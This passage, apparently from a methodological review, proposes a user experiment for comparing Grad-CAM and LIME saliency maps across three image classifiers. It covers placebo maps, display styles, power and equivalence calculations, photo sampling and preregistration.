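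Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would alter the answer). This result doesn't help compare Grad-CAM with LIME, because both are feature attribution methods. Haag also excluded studies in which people predict a model's output, such as the experiment by Khadivpour and colleagues. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that explanations add little when people already see the AI's answer and have to make the decision themselves. It doesn't cover detecting that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, the task in which Müller found saliency maps most useful.

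## The design of a comparison that could settle the question

None of the direct comparisons of Grad-CAM and LIME combines several classifiers, matching displays, and a control group that sees no maps. One experiment could do this, but it would need about 2,600 participants, more than twice as many as Colin and colleagues recruited.

### The task

Participants learn how a classifier behaves and then predict its answers. They work through nine pairs of classes that people can tell apart but networks sometimes confuse, such as wolves and huskies. For each pair, they study eight photos, each shown with the classifier's answer and a saliency map. They then see eight new photos without maps and predict which of the two classes the classifier chose for each. Each participant makes 72 predictions, the same as the number of single-photo judgements in the 2025 study by Kares and colleagues.

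The test hides the maps, as in the experiments by Colin and colleagues, so that they can't reveal the classifier's answer. "An experiment in which users predict the classifier's answer from two explanations" discusses this problem. In practice, though, people usually see the map. In a short second test, participants should therefore see new photos with the classifier's answer and the map, and judge whether the answer is right.

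The classifier should be wrong on half of the photos, so that someone who always names the animal in the photo scores 50%. This also stops a method from winning just by making people more optimistic about the classifier, a possible flaw discussed in "Experiments in which users judge how accurate a classifier is". The researchers should report separate scores for the photos the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, so that readers can work out what people would have scored with a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

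### Three classifiers, one set of photos

The first network is a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photos. The second is a ResNet50 trained on photos in which each class has its own background, such as wolves on snow and huskies on grass. If Grad-CAM's lead over LIME differs between these two networks, the cause is what they learned. The last network is a vision transformer trained on the ordinary photos, which tests whether the results apply to newer classifiers.

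All three networks need the same photos, and each must be wrong on half of them. There are eight patterns of right and wrong answers across three networks (all right, only the transformer wrong, and so on). If each pair of classes has one test photo for each pattern, every network gets four of the eight photos right. Finding these photos would probably be the hardest part of the study, because different networks often misclassify the same photos.

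LIME works on a transformer without changes, but several calculations are called Grad-CAM, so the researchers would have to choose one and publish the code.

### Separating the explanation from its display

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that either show or hide each pixel, and asked whether each map matched the object in the photo. The type of display significantly affected the answers. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. A LIME picture with five small superpixels could therefore look worse than a broad Grad-CAM heatmap even if both were equally faithful. The participants judged only the match with the object, so the study doesn't show that the display changes how well people understand a classifier.

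The new experiment should show both methods in both styles, each to a separate group:

| | Heatmap | Cut-out regions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Usual display | Only the highest-scoring fifth of the photo is visible |
| LIME | Each superpixel coloured by its weight | Usual display, also limited to a fifth of the photo |

If Grad-CAM leads both when the two methods use heatmaps and when they use masked photos, the display can't fully account for its lead. If it leads only when each method has its usual display, the display is probably responsible. *MorphoSHAP* showed people a heatmap and a masked photo side by side, which gives them more information but can't separate the effects of the two styles.

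Colin and colleagues object to adapting explanations for a user study, arguing that complexity is a real property of a method and that removing it makes a comparison unfair. This is a good reason to include each method's usual display in the experiment, but not to leave out adapted ones, because a developer who learns that LIME does better as a heatmap can draw it that way.

Some differences would remain because LIME's regions follow edges and Grad-CAM's don't. The researchers could remove these too by averaging the Grad-CAM values within LIME's superpixels, but this would require two more groups for each network.

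### People without maps and people with placebo maps

The checklist by Rong and colleagues recommends a baseline without explanations and, in comparative studies, one with random explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gives a reason for the random baseline, arguing that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make people more satisfied than no explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness*, a 2026 study of explanations written by language models, made its placebos by pairing each case with an explanation written for another case. Participants judging the size of a model's error were right 47.9% of the time with the real explanations, 45.8% with the swapped ones and 45.0% with none, differences that could easily be due to chance. Participants were more confident with either kind of explanation than with none, although the evidence for the swapped ones was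 borderline.

Swapping maps between photos would not work for the classifier that relies on backgrounds. Nearly all its maps mark the background, so a map from the wrong photo would still reveal the bias. A better placebo moves each Grad-CAM heatmap to a random position and shuffles LIME's weights among the superpixels.

Each method needs its own placebo in each display. Adding the real maps and the group without maps gives nine groups for each classifier, or 27 in total.

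### How many people the experiment needs

The starting point is the 3-point gap in single-photo error rates between LIME and Grad-CAM users in the study by Kares and colleagues, with its 95% interval from 1 to 6. Half the width of this interval is 2.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.27. With about 47 people using Grad-CAM and 69 using LIME, the standard deviation $s$ of people's scores follows from

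$$1.27=s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{47}+\tfrac{1}{69}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\approx 6.7$$

The published limits are rounded to whole points, so any value from 5.4 to 8.0 would fit. The study's other intervals for the error rate narrow the range to between 6.2 and 6.9, so 6.5 is a reasonable middle value.

The usual formula for the number of people per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.7\times 6.5^2}{3^2}\approx 74$$

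Here $d$ is the gap the study should detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. A small correction for estimating $s$ from the data brings the answer to about 75.

This applies only if everyone makes 72 predictions. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give the formula for other numbers:

$$s=\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}}$$

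In this formula, $\sigma_b$ is how much people differ in skill, $\sigma_w$ is the random variation in a single prediction, and $k$ is the number of predictions per person. The average error rate of the two groups was about 38.5%, so $\sigma_w^2$ is roughly 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.237, and $\sigma_w$ is 48.7 points. Over 72 predictions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 48.7/√72, or 5.7 points. That leaves only 3.1 points for $\sigma_b$, since 5.7² + 3.1² is about 6.5², so most of the variation between participants' scores was luck.

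With five predictions, the standard deviation rises to 22 points, and the experiment needs about 850 people per group:

| Predictions per person | Standard deviation of scores (points) | People per group | Predictions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.0 | 843 | 4,215 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 223 | 4,460 |
| 72 | 6.5 | 74 | 5,328 |
| 144 | 5.1 | 46 | 6,624 |

The 2022 experiment had 100 viewers per method with five predictions each. By the same calculation, its power to detect a 3-point gap was about 16%, even ignoring the complication of the second explanation.

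These figures hold only if people in the new study vary as much as those in 2025, all photos are equally difficult, and one prediction doesn't affect the next. Baker and colleagues warn that practice and tiredness can make one prediction affect the next, which is a reason not to ask each person for 144 predictions. The figures also depend on a true gap of 3 points. The true gap may be smaller, because gaps that reach significance in small studies tend to be overestimates. If it is 2 points, the study would need 166 people per group, with 72 predictions each.

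### Photos are a sample too

The calculation so far accounts only for chance differences in which people take part. The researchers also choose a few photos from millions, and Grad-CAM might do better than LIME on some and worse on others. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that averaging each person's score over all the stimuli, as Kares and colleagues did, ignores this variation. A difference can then be statistically significant but disappear with new photos.

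*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, argues that most researchers would doubt a study of five people per condition if the people varied a lot, yet many make essentially the same mistake with their stimuli.

When each person sees one method and every photo appears with both, the formula by Judd and colleagues can be written as

$$SE^2=\frac{2}{n}\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\Big)+\frac{\tau^2}{q}$$

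$SE$ is the standard error of the gap between the methods, $q$ is the number of different photos, and $\tau$ is how much the gap varies from photo to photo. More participants reduce only the first term.

Nobody has published a value of $\tau$ for Grad-CAM and LIME, so suppose it is 10 points. With 75 people per group and the same 72 photos for everyone, the standard error is 1.59 points and the power is 47% instead of 80%. Even with unlimited participants, power would never exceed 72%. With 600 photos, about 86 people per group would be enough for 80% power.

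In the new experiment, the researchers prepare 75 pairs of classes with eight test photos each, 600 photos in all, and give each participant nine pairs. Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of answers per person, giving each person different stimuli is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. Each set of nine pairs goes to one person in every group, so that the difficulty is equal across groups.

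The eight photos of each pair may have similar gaps, and would then provide less information than eight independent photos. In the worst case, the 600 photos would provide only as much information as 75 independent ones, and the power with 86 people per group would fall to about 50%. A pilot study should measure how much the gap varies between pairs before the researchers choose the number of pairs and people.

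For the analysis, they can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people and between photos together:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+u_i+v_j+w_jx_i$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ predicts correctly on photo $j$, and $x_i$ indicates which method that person saw. The person's skill is $u_i$, the photo's easiness is $v_j$, and $w_j$ is how much the gap between the methods on that photo differs from the average gap $\beta_1$. A similar pair of terms can account for the pairs of classes.

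It is easy to forget that an explanation's effect can vary from image to image. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, included random effects for people and images, which few studies of saliency maps do, but their model allowed images to differ only in difficulty. They also based their sample size on the number of guesses without allowing for clustering, so their true power was probably below the 93% they report.

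*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for instance 40 people and 40 stimuli. The new experiment would collect more than 6,000 per group because a right-or-wrong answer gives less information than a reaction time, and because the expected difference between groups is small.

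A replication should use new photos as well as new people, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends. Reusing the old photos would also carry over whatever was peculiar about them.

### How to show that there is no difference

To claim that Grad-CAM and LIME are equally good, researchers would need an equivalence test, which starts with choosing the smallest difference that would matter.

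Three points is a sensible limit. It amounts to about two photos in 72, and few developers would switch methods for a smaller difference. It is also the gap found in 2025, so a result that excludes it would contradict that finding. The 10-point limit that Baer and colleagues used for their simulated curves would be too wide, because it would count the 2025 gap as no difference.

The procedure Lakens describes uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a Grad-CAM lead of 3 points or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a LIME lead of that size. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can treat the methods as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

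Lakens's formula gives the sample size if the true difference is zero:

$$n=2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\Big(\frac{6.5}{3}\Big)^2\approx 81$$

With the variation between 600 photos included, this becomes 96 people per group. The standard error is then 1.02 points, and the result depends on the size of the observed gap:

| Observed gap, in either direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 1.3 points | Equivalent within 3 points |
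| 1.3 to 2.0 points | Undecided |
| Above 2.0 points | One method is better |

A stricter limit requires more participants, and ruling out a gap of 2 points would take about 280 people per group. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial, explains several ways to justify the choice of limit. If there is no practical or theoretical basis for one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. Whatever the basis, they should choose the limit before they see the data.

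With 96 people in each of the 27 groups, the experiment needs 2,592 participants. At the £6 per person that Kares and colleagues paid, it would cost about £16,000, and a longer session would cost more. Kim and colleagues ran one of their Grad-CAM studies with 50 people for $70, and they consider time and expertise bigger obstacles than money.

Groups of 96 are enough to compare Grad-CAM with LIME within one display and one classifier. They are less suited to testing whether the gap between the two methods changes from one display to another, because that test compares two uncertain gaps. The change would have to be about 4 points for the test to have 80% power to detect it, or larger if the change varies between photos. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a more flexible approach, in which researchers simulate the experiment many times and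 count how often it gives a clear answer.

A team with less money could start with one classifier and 864 people. The biased ResNet50 would be the best choice, since it has a simple rule that the maps ought to reveal. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a user study from 2020, also limited its design. It varied only whether people saw saliency maps and whether they saw the classifier's scores, to balance the number of factors against the number of participants and the length of the study.

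### Fixing the settings in advance

LIME can produce a different map each time it runs, so a study that uses one run per photo tests only one of the possible maps for that photo. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed or using a deterministic sampling method. A fixed seed lets other researchers reproduce the maps, but those maps may not be typical of LIME. A better study would run LIME ten times on each photo with published seeds and show each participant one of the ten maps at random.

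The researchers should also report how well the runs agree. Telnoff and colleagues define consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$C=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho(\xi_a,\xi_b)$$

$R$ is the number of runs, $\xi_a$ is the list of superpixel weights from run $a$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two lists. Ten runs give 45 pairs of lists.

The values differ greatly between studies. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and found a Kendall's W of 0.889, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. Telnoff and colleagues found 0.43 for scanned documents with LIME's default segmentation. *Inpainting Insights* may have found a higher value partly because it counted only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, which are probably the easiest to rank consistently.

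If agreement is low, the researchers should increase the number of altered copies or reduce the number of superpixels before they recruit anyone. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* points out that there is no guidance on how many superpixels LIME can handle. Bansal and colleagues found that the maps also change with the number of copies, so the researchers should report both numbers, along with the segmentation algorithm, the filling colour, the Grad-CAM layer, and the colour scale and transparency of the overlay.

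A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before collecting data. It should contain all these settings, the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants, the 3-point limit and the statistical model. Without this plan, a researcher with two tests, two displays and three classifiers could present whichever comparison favours one method as the main result. Rong and colleagues also recommend a pilot study and interviews with experts before choosing measures.

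### Which people to recruit

The participants should come from the group the conclusion is about. The 2025 results, for example, are most relevant to technology graduates. Colin and colleagues point out that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

To test a general claim about laypeople, researchers can recruit participants through an online platform. To test a claim about radiologists, they need radiologists and medical images, and they will probably not find 96 radiologists per group. Collecting more predictions from each person can partly compensate, but even with 144 each, they would need 46 radiologists per group to detect a 3-point gap. With fewer radiologists, they should aim only to detect a larger difference and say so in the preregistration.

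### Controlled or realistic?

In the design above, people predict how a classifier will label photos of animals and objects that they could easily name themselves, which hardly anyone does at work. Kim and colleagues say the same of their own tests. They would ideally evaluate explanations with experts or end users in a real application, for instance by asking bird experts which method they would choose for identifying species.

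The age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues is closer to real use. Most of its 1,058 participants saw a network's estimate. Some also saw a saliency map made with integrated gradients. Others saw a map from a different network that had learned to use the background, or a random map of blobs near the edge of the photo.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Only the face | 10.0 |
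| The network's estimate | 8.4 |
| The estimate with a normal map | 8.0 |
| The estimate with a map from the biased network | 8.5 |
| The estimate with a random map | 8.7 |

The network's estimate clearly helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference to accuracy. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the normal ones 5.37. One participant noticed that the network recognised the face poorly but accepted its estimates because they seemed mostly correct.

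The best argument for realistic tasks is that someone who has learned to predict a classifier perfectly may still ignore the explanation map when she has a decision to make. If so, a 3-point lead on a prediction test has no practical value.

However, a realistic task is a poor way to compare two methods. When people can do well without looking at the map, Grad-CAM and LIME will get similar scores even if one describes the classifier much better. If a difference appears, it may come from how clearly people can see the object under the overlay. The section "Games and recognition tests that reveal an image piece by piece" describes a similar confusion between recognising an object and understanding a classifier. In the controlled experiment, the researchers know what the biased network relies on and can check whether people identified it.

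The controlled experiment should therefore come first, because it can show whether either method teaches people anything about a classifier. If one does, a second experiment can test whether its maps improve a real decision, such as whether to put a faulty classifier into use. That experiment needs only three groups, which see the classifier's answers with the better method's maps, with its placebo, or without maps.
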